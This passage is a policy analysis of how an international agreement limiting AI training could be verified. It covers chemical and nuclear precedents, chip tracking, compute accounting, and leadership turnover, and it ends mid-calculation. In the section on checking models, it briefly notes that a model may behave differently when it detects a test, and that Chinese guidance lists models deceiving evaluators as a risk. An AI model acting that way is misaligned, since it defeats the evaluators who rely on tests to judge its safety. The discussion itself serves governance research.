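Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and international teams oversaw their removal and destruction. But the declaration was incomplete. Syria had listed 26 sites, and the OPCW later received information pointing to more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

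Attacks continued, and the OPCW's own investigators could establish that chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. Identifying the attackers was the task of a joint team that the Security Council had created with the OPCW in 2015. Russia began vetoing the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017, when the team was about to blame the Syrian government for another sarin attack.

Britain then took the question to the OPCW's full membership, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 the members adopted the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which allowed the organisation to identify perpetrators. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded a vote of 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions. The members also defeated five proposed amendments. The decision needed two thirds of the votes for and against, and it got 77%. If abstentions had counted, support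 would have been 62% and the proposal would have failed.

They first used it in April 2020, when they concluded that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with chemical weapons in March 2017. HSToday reported that the Executive Council inferred from this that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty "largely symbolic", and it did not make President Bashar al-Assad disclose the rest of his weapons.

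Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors confirmed that undeclared munitions had been found, some of which resembled those used at Ghouta and Ltamenah, according to cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said the finds confirmed its earlier view that Assad's government had withheld information. The new Syrian authorities have an interest in blaming Assad, but the inspectors examined the weapons themselves. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, though 19 of 26 questions about the original declaration were still open in August, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

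The Syrian case suggests that a body can keep working against a great power's wishes if that power has only one vote among many. Russia argues instead that a majority of Western states and their friends turned a technical agency into a political weapon. Newstalk's *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship* (2018) reported Moscow's reaction to the vote. Critics also point to two former OPCW inspectors who disputed the organisation's report on a chlorine attack in Douma in 2018. The investigators later re-examined the case and blamed the Syrian air force, but leaked documents had already damaged confidence in the first report. The 2026 finds are strong evidence that Assad hid weapons, though they do not resolve every objection about each attack.

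### A test-ban network without inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs 307 of a planned network of 337 facilities that check for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

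On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The same day, the CTBTO (2026) stated that it had detected no event consistent with one at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna soon cited this statement to defend China. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75, and that China had muffled it by setting it off in a large underground chamber. On 17 February the CTBTO issued a second statement, which reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far too weak for it to determine their cause with confidence.

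The two statements are consistent, but the first was much easier to misread as a finding of innocence. A verification body should report what its instruments could have missed as prominently as what they recorded, especially when it cannot inspect the site. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, explains that the CTBTO cannot investigate the American claim further without on-site inspections, which the treaty allows only after it takes effect. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia.

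An American official could argue that the network lets cheats test below its detection threshold, and that a body unable to check a serious accusation is of limited use. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests. But the network also restrained the United States as the accuser, because other governments could examine the same data. Eleven days after the accusation, none had confirmed it, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Without shared data, they would have had to choose between the American and Chinese accounts.

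The network also kept operating in Russia after the country withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, confirmed in Chernenko's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that Russia still runs its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna. Governments may tolerate monitoring more easily when the same network also covers their rivals.

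### What studies of these precedents recommend for AI

Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and concluded that robust verification is essential. Their clearest contrast is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees from 1973 to 1991, and the West learned its scale only from defectors. This is good evidence that an enormous violation can go undetected under a ban without checks, though it does not show that inspectors would have found the programme. When the United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, its ambassador argued that a cheating country could still hide significant work in undeclared facilities.

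They also recommend that an AI body recruit strong technical staff, adapt quickly as the technology changes and perhaps give the leading AI powers permanent seats or extra decision-making power. The last idea could undermine the others if extra power meant a veto, because the United States or China could then block findings against itself. On the IAEA's Board, 13 of 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, but those 13 cannot outvote the other 22. An AI body could copy that arrangement and still find against either country.

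Krawec looked for tools that governments and researchers could start using sooner. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), she examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a state is keeping its nuclear commitments. The agency compares what the state reports with what inspectors find and what other sources reveal, so a false declaration has to pass several checks. Krawec rated a public database of AI news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible because it would need nobody's permission. She rated the feasibility of voluntary disclosures by AI companies as medium, and that of compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre as low, because the lists would require a central body with the power to demand them.

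These ratings reflect what is practical more than what would detect cheating. A company planning a secret training run would leave it out of both its announcements and its voluntary disclosures, so comparing the two would reveal little. Krawec recommends adding third-party measurements and inspections, which would provide an independent check, but they require the access that states are least ready to grant. The database could still help inspectors decide where to look if an agreement came later.

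*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* raises a deeper objection to copying the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being as skilled as the bomb designers. An AI model's capabilities leave no such traces, and judging them may take as much expertise as building the model. The objection is serious for an agreement that limits what models can do, but less so for one that limits computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI chips with the ingredients of chemical weapons, which OPCW inspectors already track.

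Verifiers may themselves need checking. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a separate body to approve AI verifiers, limit each to the fields it knows and review the quality of its work. A verifier of AI tutors for schools, for instance, should not automatically be allowed to assess cyber capabilities. The proposal would help keep out unqualified or conflicted organisations, but in an agreement between states, the parties would still have to decide who appoints the reviewers.

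None of this is likely to happen quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data centre inspections as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on a template for its inspection agreements until the early 1970s.

### When a great power rejects an accurate finding

Suppose an AI verification body has every property described above and reports, on sound evidence, that the United States has trained a model beyond an agreed cap. The US government could call the evidence a fabrication and carry on, and China's government could do the same if the report were about China. No court can make either government stop, and either can veto action by the Security Council.

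The finding could still change what other governments do. China might already know about the violation from its own spies, but its partners would have reason to doubt a Chinese accusation. With the earlier numbers, a listener would be 41% sure of a violation after an accusation from a suspect source and 91% sure after one from a trusted body. A government that had to be at least 80% sure before joining sanctions would join only if the accusation came from the trusted body. A trusted finding might therefore get the wronged superpower the penalties it needs from its partners, especially if they had already passed automatic bans.

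It would also let China resume training without looking like the first to break the deal, and make it harder for a reluctant partner to claim uncertainty. Officials, legislators and company staff in the United States might press their government to comply, though none of the weapons cases is good evidence for this.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq gives some idea of what a state can lose by ignoring inspectors. The United States could not get the Security Council to authorise the war and invaded anyway, without several close allies. In the Gulf War of 1991, allies had paid most of the American bill. The inspectors' reports were only part of the reason for the difference, because the 1991 war was a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but they gave hesitant governments a solid argument for refusing to take part in 2003.

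A rejected finding can still be useful years later. In Syria, the OPCW's files helped guide the search for Assad's weapons once he had gone, but that was nine years after the attack on Ltamenah. If a secret training run could produce an irreversible lead within a year, other governments would have to act on the finding within months. Even then, their trade sanctions might be too weak to outweigh the lead.

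## What a verification body could establish about AI

Governments would first have to write their promises as claims that evidence can confirm or contradict, such as a limit on the computation used to train any one model. Inspectors cannot check a promise to do "no dangerous training", because no instrument measures how dangerous a training run is. A verification body would then have to find out where each country's AI chips are, how much computation they have done, which models were trained on them and which tests those models have passed.

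The table below lists the evidence an inspector would need for each claim. Its readiness ratings are judgements based mainly on two surveys. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) works out how the United States and China could check each other's claims. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades 20 methods from deployable today to speculative.

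| Claim | Evidence an inspector would need | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are where the state says they are | Chip counts on site, cameras, factory and sales records | Works today, if the state grants access |
| The state has no large hidden data centre | Satellite images, electricity records, sales records, informants | Works today for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| A site has not exceeded the limit on computation | Logs of each job, measurements of power and network traffic | Rough estimates today; reliable ones need development |
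| The operator trained the model it declared, in the way it declared | Saved records of the training, which the verifier partly repeats | Needs development |
| The model in use passed the agreed tests | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions soon; secure ones need development |
| The model is safe | An agreed way to measure safety | Speculative |

A model could still be dangerous even if every claim but the last were verified. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation, and developers can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computing time before it responds. But according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), researchers cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for another party. Most proposals therefore start with computation, which is easier to measure.

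### Finding the chips

Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips, check them for tampering and install cameras to make sure none are removed. MIRI thinks this could begin almost immediately. Inspections require a lot of staff, and inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time, so the cameras and the building's security matter as much as the count.

A chip could also confirm its location remotely. A server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 km away, and several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, however, and a government that extracted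 the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Today's chips may not be secure enough to prevent that.

Chips that a state has not declared are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million. But Epoch had established where only 15% of the chips physically are, in a survey that looked only for large data centres.

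Satellites can fairly reliably find a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a tiny sample and intelligence agencies may do better.

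How much these blind spots matter depends on the limit an agreement sets on training runs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. The next table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed.

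| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Can satellites find it, if nobody tries to hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9½ months | About 800 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 month | About 80 years | Rarely |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Usually |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months | Yes |

To break the higher limit, a violator would need a site so large that outsiders would probably notice it. It could break the lower limit within a month using about $30 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. A stricter limit therefore covers more of the dangerous work but is harder for outsiders to check from a distance.

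Koopmanschap and Barten also could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried seriously to hide them, though the largest would be difficult to hide. Operators can also spread one training run over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet connections, although frontier models are far larger. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for buildings. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement began.

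### Measuring what the chips have done

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit how the chips are used, which researchers call compute accounting. The operator logs every job, the inspectors check a sample of the logs, and the operator has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

A small sample of records can be enough. If 1% of the records are false and the verifier picks 300 at random, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. This works only if the operator has to hand over a sealed version of the records before learning which ones the verifier will pick. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design based on this principle, in which devices on the network capture the evidence and separate computers with no outside connection evaluate it later.

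The computing capacity left unexplained is a bigger problem. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, 126 times the lower limit. To rule out a single banned run, the operator would have to account for more than 99% of the site's capacity, including time when chips were supposedly idle. The site could not reach the higher limit of 10²⁷ operations in a year even if it did nothing else, so under that limit there would be no banned run to rule out.

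Power meters can help to show whether chips were idle, but they cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would cause false alarms. Programs that combine power readings with network traffic and other measurements have recognised training with 95% accuracy when operators were not trying to disguise their activity, but nobody has systematically tested these programs against operators who were.

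Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and an operator who controls the chip's software may be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, if chip companies began work at the start of 2027, the meters would come into wide use between 2032 and 2035.

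### Checking what a model is and what it can do

A verifier can check what an operator trained by repeating part of the training. During training, the operator regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers learned so far. The verifier takes one saved version, trains it for a short stretch with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the next saved version. If the two do not match, the operator may have lied about the data, the code or the model.

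They may also fail to match for an innocent reason. AI chips split calculations into many parallel parts and round the results, so the same job can give slightly different answers each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how this lets a cheat plausibly blame any difference on noise. Software that makes the results exactly repeatable would remove that excuse, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has described such software in the technical report on its V4 model.

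A verifier also needs to know that the records are genuine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The device is still a schematic design.

A verifier testing a finished model must also be sure that it is the one the company actually uses, and not a weaker substitute. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists this among the claims that verification tools could support, though Amodo builds such tools and has an interest in promoting them. Trusted execution environments could help. These are sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. According to Ansari, the versions on AI chips do not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier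 training uses thousands.

Even with a secure test, an inspector might be able to certify only that a model had passed it, not that the model was safe. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. China's latest AI safety guidance lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

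Rivals will also want to know who carried out the test. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the American company Anthropic assessed its Mythos model alone or had help from other institutions. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no independent evaluator in China has a right to follow a model's training from inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that kind of access for AI companies, but American law does not require it. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government either. An international body would therefore have few official American records to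 start from.

### How the main proposals combine these methods

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a group led from Oxford University, proposes one of the most complete systems. Narrow-purpose verification devices would be installed in data centres, and a separate data centre would be built that all parties had verified. The devices would supply evidence about what the chips were doing, and the shared centre would check that evidence and release only the result. Because each device would do one simple thing, both sides could examine it for hidden functions more easily than they could a general-purpose computer.

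The researchers deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites, rapid improvement in methods, and treaties that cover even secret military uses. They concluded that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then, because the devices are mobile and armies keep them secret.

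The five-year figure is a forecast, and experts disagree widely about the hardware it depends on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported that estimates for producing hardware at scale that rival states could use to check each other ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Nobody has built a full system and let a hostile government try to defeat it, so there is little evidence to settle the disagreement.

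Mauricio Baker and colleagues took a different approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review. From a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they described six "largely independent" layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what a chip does
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
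- sensors near the chips, such as power meters
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance on its own. At present, operators could probably get around the three technical layers, which need years of research. The three that rely on people could start sooner, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. These three are also not fully independent, because a government that restricts a secret project to a few trusted people and watches them closely weakens whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once.

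*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These correspond roughly to the methods above: inspection and audit by people, technical proof that a computation took place as declared, and monitoring built into chips and data centres. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Chinese and Western researchers published it jointly on 24 November 2026. It does not commit either government, but negotiators could use its shared categories as a starting point.

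### What several imperfect checks add up to

None of these methods is reliable enough alone, so most proposals combine several. Suppose three independent checks each catch 40% of violations. A violation escapes all three with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, so together they catch 78.4%. In the example of states A and B, a cap with no outside penalty needed at least a 50% chance of timely exposure, which the three checks would provide together but not individually.

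The calculation fails if the checks depend on the same access. Suppose inspectors can enter only 40% of the sites where a violation might take place. Even if counting chips, reading logs and interviewing staff each work perfectly at those sites, all three catch the same 40% of violations and miss the same 60%, so using all three detects no more than using one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Some, such as satellite images, need little or none, others need the suspected state's approval, and others need rules about the hardware. A body that combined methods from all three groups would be less likely to lose all its checks when a host state refused access.

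More checks also mean more false alarms. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so an agreement might easily cover 500 sites. If a single check wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites each month, it produces five false accusations a month, or 60 a year. With three independent checks of this kind, the number depends on how many must agree before the body accuses anyone.

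| When the body accuses a site | Violations caught | False accusations a month at 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| One check raises the alarm | 78.4% | About 15 |
| Two checks agree | 35.2% | About 0.15, or one every seven months |
| All three agree | 6.4% | One in about 170 years |

A verification body that falsely accused a government 15 times a month would soon lose its credibility. If it waited for two checks to agree, it would miss almost two thirds of violations. It would do better to treat a single alarm as a reason to ask questions or visit the site, and to make an accusation only after the visit. But that would mean around 15 unnecessary visits a month, which governments would have to agree to in advance.

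### Whether the alarm comes in time

A violation that inspectors discover too late may be as damaging as one they never discover. Suppose a verification system has a 20% chance of detecting a secret project in any given month. It will detect 49% of such projects within three months, 74% within six and 93% within a year. This is a good system if the breakout time is a year, but if it is three months, the system falls just short of the 50% that deterrence required without a penalty.

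The other parties also need time to respond. If the breakout time is three months and they take two months to investigate, argue and decide, only a detection in the first month comes early enough, and the chance of that is 20%. Faster procedures could therefore improve deterrence as much as better sensors would.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if a regime detects a banned training run only after the state has trained and copied the model, other governments learn about the run without having had any warning. Destroying the data centre would not destroy the copies. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and consequences that the parties have agreed on beforehand.

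Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could arrive too late to stop a state from crossing the compute limit. An accused state has about six days before it must admit them, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in three. But breakout, meaning an irreversible lead, would probably take much larger runs, or many of them, because the limit is well below what existing models have already used. Each run would give inspectors another chance to detect the violation. Nobody knows how long breakout would take, so governments cannot yet say how fast verification has to be.

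### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

States want proof that their rivals are complying but do not want to expose their own model weights, military projects or trade secrets. Evidence of compliance often reveals such secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and when they were busy. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, and perhaps which sites its armed forces use. If an inspector copied a model's weights, the inspector's government could run the model itself.

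Daley compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large and fixed and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look inside and may learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A frontier data centre is large and visible, like a silo, but like a fermenter it has several uses. Its operator may use the same chips to train a banned model, answer customers' questions and analyse intelligence.

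A similar dispute kept underground explosions out of the first nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union feared would be used for spying. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures. The treaty they signed that year banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where intrusive inspections were unnecessary. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Governments might similarly agree to inspect commercial data centres but not military ones, and the most dangerous training could then move to the uninspected sites.

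Supporters of privacy-preserving methods think AI negotiators can avoid this choice. An article in Lawfare describes how one party could run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. For example, the program could check a year of training records and report only whether they were above or below the limit. Nuclear negotiators in 1963 had nothing comparable. A shared data centre like the one in the Oxford proposal would serve the same purpose physically, since both sides could guard the building and neither could take anything out.

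These methods should ease the conflict, but they depend on hardware that a powerful government might be able to break into. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expected that some states could defeat the confidentiality features in today's chips. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal information if the verifier asks often enough. Daley warns that a series of such reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

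Daley thinks this could become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying hands over less data. Its rival is then less sure that it is complying and demands more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Opponents of a deal can always point to some remaining way to cheat and call the agreement unverifiable. To slow this, Daley suggests that the inspected state should be able to check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Both states would still have to accept that some information will leak and that compliance can't be fully confirmed.

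Joint experiments before any treaty could give both sides a better idea of how much leakage and doubt to expect. Before governments agreed on the nuclear test-ban treaty, scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of its monitoring network. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. AI developers are unlikely to wait two decades, so the experiments would have to be much quicker.

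The two governments could also begin with a more modest agreement that Daley considers, under which they would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, without any cap. Each side could keep developing AI and would give up only the ability to surprise the other. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs, but a missed violation would harm the other side less, because that side would not have held back its own research. Even so, a government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival advance warning.

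## Elections, changes of leader and the reliability of commitments

Inspectors who check what a government is doing now cannot tell what the next government will do. A limit on AI training might have to last for decades, through many changes of leader in the countries that signed it or promised to enforce it. Political scientists disagree about how much a change of leader weakens such promises. Democracies replace their leaders often, yet their alliances tend to last longer than those of other states.

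### Three ways an election can weaken a promise

Leaders may ignore benefits that will arrive after they leave office. Imagine that a country loses 1 point a year for four years by capping training, and that the cap then prevents a disaster in the fifth year that would have lost it 10 points. The country gains 6 points overall. But a leader who cares only about what happens during his own time in office, and has a 30% chance of being in office in the fifth year, expects to lose 4 points and gain only 3, so he refuses the cap. Real leaders also care about their parties and their place in history. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump when they met in November that his efforts "will go down in history", as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

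An election can also bring in a successor with different supporters. An AI cap would cost chip makers, AI companies and their investors a lot of money, while its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. A leader who relies on those companies for support has more reason to abandon the cap than one who relies on workers afraid of losing their jobs to AI.

Finally, other governments can see an election coming. They may hold back their own concessions until they know whom they will be dealing with.

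The table applies these three problems to a party, a guarantor and the states that control a verification body.

| Problem | Party to the agreement | Guarantor | States that control a verification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader ignores later benefits | Rejects a cap whose benefits would come under a successor | Avoids a costly penalty now and leaves the damaged reputation to a successor | Cut the inspection budget, since a missed violation may emerge only years later |
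| Successor has different supporters | Leaves the agreement | Declines to enforce a predecessor's promise | Stop paying, or replace the body's head |
| Others wait for the election | Its rival postpones concessions | A violator waits for a less willing government | A suspect state delays access until its friends control the board |

Even a small change in how far ahead a leader looks can stop a guarantor from acting. In an earlier example, a guarantor would lose 8 points by acting and 9 by not acting, made up of a stake worth 6 and a reputation worth 3, so it acted. A leader about to retire might count only half of the reputational loss. Not acting would then lose 7.5 points, less than the 8 lost by acting, so the guarantor would do nothing.

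José Bustani's career at the OPCW shows how a change of leader in one large member state can affect a verification body. The members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, when Bill Clinton was US president. Two years later, George W. Bush's administration led the campaign that removed him.

### Whether democracies keep their alliances

Most of the evidence on changes of leader comes from military alliances, because states have signed hundreds of them and historians know how most ended. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They separated ordinary handovers from those that brought in a leader with different domestic supporters, and checked whether the state then ended an alliance before its scheduled date. A change of supporters made early termination more likely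 in authoritarian states but had no effect in democracies.

The kind of handover matters because many new leaders have the same backers as their predecessors and little reason to change course. Leeds and Mattes later released a data set on changes in leaders' support, described in Rice University's *New data provides scholars insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) explains that a new group of supporters matters less in a democracy because the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives a new leader less incentive and fewer opportunities to change foreign policy.

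*Terminating Alliances* (Leeds and Savun, 2007) examines a sample of two-state alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Members were more likely to break the terms after a shift in power, a change in domestic institutions or a new outside alliance. Democracies were less likely than other states to break the terms once the analysis accounted for such changes.

An alliance can last for decades because nobody tests it. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, therefore looked at whether states intervened to help their allies, and concluded that democracies were less reliable. They argue that most voters have little reason to study foreign policy, so organised interest groups gain influence over it, and each change of government can alter which groups benefit. On this view, democracies' informal promises are harder to believe, so democracies have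 the most to gain from formal commitments, which is why their alliances last.

The two findings can both be true, since staying in an alliance is different from fighting for an ally. If they carry over to AI, a democracy could be a fairly dependable party to an agreement but a less dependable guarantor, because a guarantor's new government has to carry out a demanding promise made by its predecessor rather than just leave a policy in place.

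Allies of all kinds have been less reliable in war than scholars once thought. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) found that states honoured their commitments about 50% of the time between 1816 and 2003, compared with an earlier estimate of about 75%. Even 50% would be enough in the example where a guarantor had to act about one time in three. The figure probably understates how reliable alliances are in general, because attackers are more likely to pick victims whose allies look unreliable.

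Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders design limited alliances that they expect to be able to keep. Nieman and Gibler (2023) argue in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* that reliability comes from a state's geopolitical surroundings and its opportunities to break a promise. They note that Poland raised its military budget by 60% after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although President Joe Biden had pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. If they are right, the good record of democracies may not carry over to an AI race, where the surroundings would be hostile and the reward for breaking a promise could be very large.

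An unreliable guarantor can be worse than none. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* notes that states often spend less on their own forces when they have allies, so a state whose ally fails to come to its aid may be weaker than if it had never had an ally.

### Why a leader who can lose office may be easier to believe

Frequent elections could even make a promise firmer. McGillivray and Smith (2005) showed how in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, using a mathematical model of two states that can cooperate or cheat but observe each other imperfectly. In the model, when a leader cheats, the other state refuses to cooperate until that leader leaves office, then offers to start again with the successor.

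The citizens then remove their leader if they would gain more from renewed cooperation than they would lose by removing him. If they would gain 10 points and lose 2, they remove him. In a dictatorship, where they might lose 15, they keep him. A leader who is easy to replace knows that being caught breaking a promise would end his career, so other states can believe more ambitious promises from him. The model explains how democracies could have both more turnover and more reliable commitments, but it does not test the idea on real agreements.

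This mechanism fits AI agreements badly in two respects. The punishment depends on citizens wanting the old cooperation back, and a leader who had won a permanent lead by cheating might be popular. A president in his last term also does not face re-election, although his party still faces the voters. The mechanism should work better for lesser violations, such as refusing an inspection, where the country would lose more from the breakdown in cooperation than it had gained from the violation.

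### Negotiating before an election

A partner can sometimes do better by negotiating before an election than by waiting for the result. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models a government that bargains with a foreign government before and after an election. The foreign government offers payments or other concessions in return for cooperation. Terms agreed before the election remain the standing offer afterwards, but a new government can demand better ones or withdraw.

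Voters in the model choose between a party friendlier to the agreement and one more hostile to it. The hostile party can extract more concessions from foreigners because they believe its threat to leave, but it may also leave when voters would rather stay. A generous deal helps the friendlier party because it makes voters more eager to protect what they have.

If the party friendlier to an agreement is in office, both governments gain from a generous deal just before the election, and they may sign one that would not have been worthwhile otherwise. If the hostile party is in office, a generous deal would help its opponents, so agreement becomes harder as the election approaches. As supporting evidence, Buisseret and Bernhardt cite the finding that countries negotiating loans from the International Monetary Fund within six months of an election had to accept less demanding labour reforms.

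China would therefore have reason to wait for the November 2028 American presidential election if it expected a friendlier successor, but might do better to offer good terms early if it expected a more hostile one. This assumes that the deal influences votes. When it does not, the model predicts that beliefs about the next government do not affect whether the two sides sign.

Elections also affect when governments ratify agreements they have signed. For 41 global environmental agreements between 1976 and 1999, the pace of ratification varied substantially in the years around elections. Leaders have a reason to delay ratifying a burdensome agreement until after the vote. In developing countries, which often take on lighter duties, they may have more reason to ratify beforehand. An AI agreement that takes effect only after several legislatures approve it could be delayed for years because their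 elections fall at different times.

### How fast a guarantee could decay

The earlier compliance condition required a guarantor to be willing to act with a probability *q* of at least 0.3125. Let *q* start at 0.9, and let each new term of office keep a willing guarantor willing with probability 0.7. After *n* new terms,

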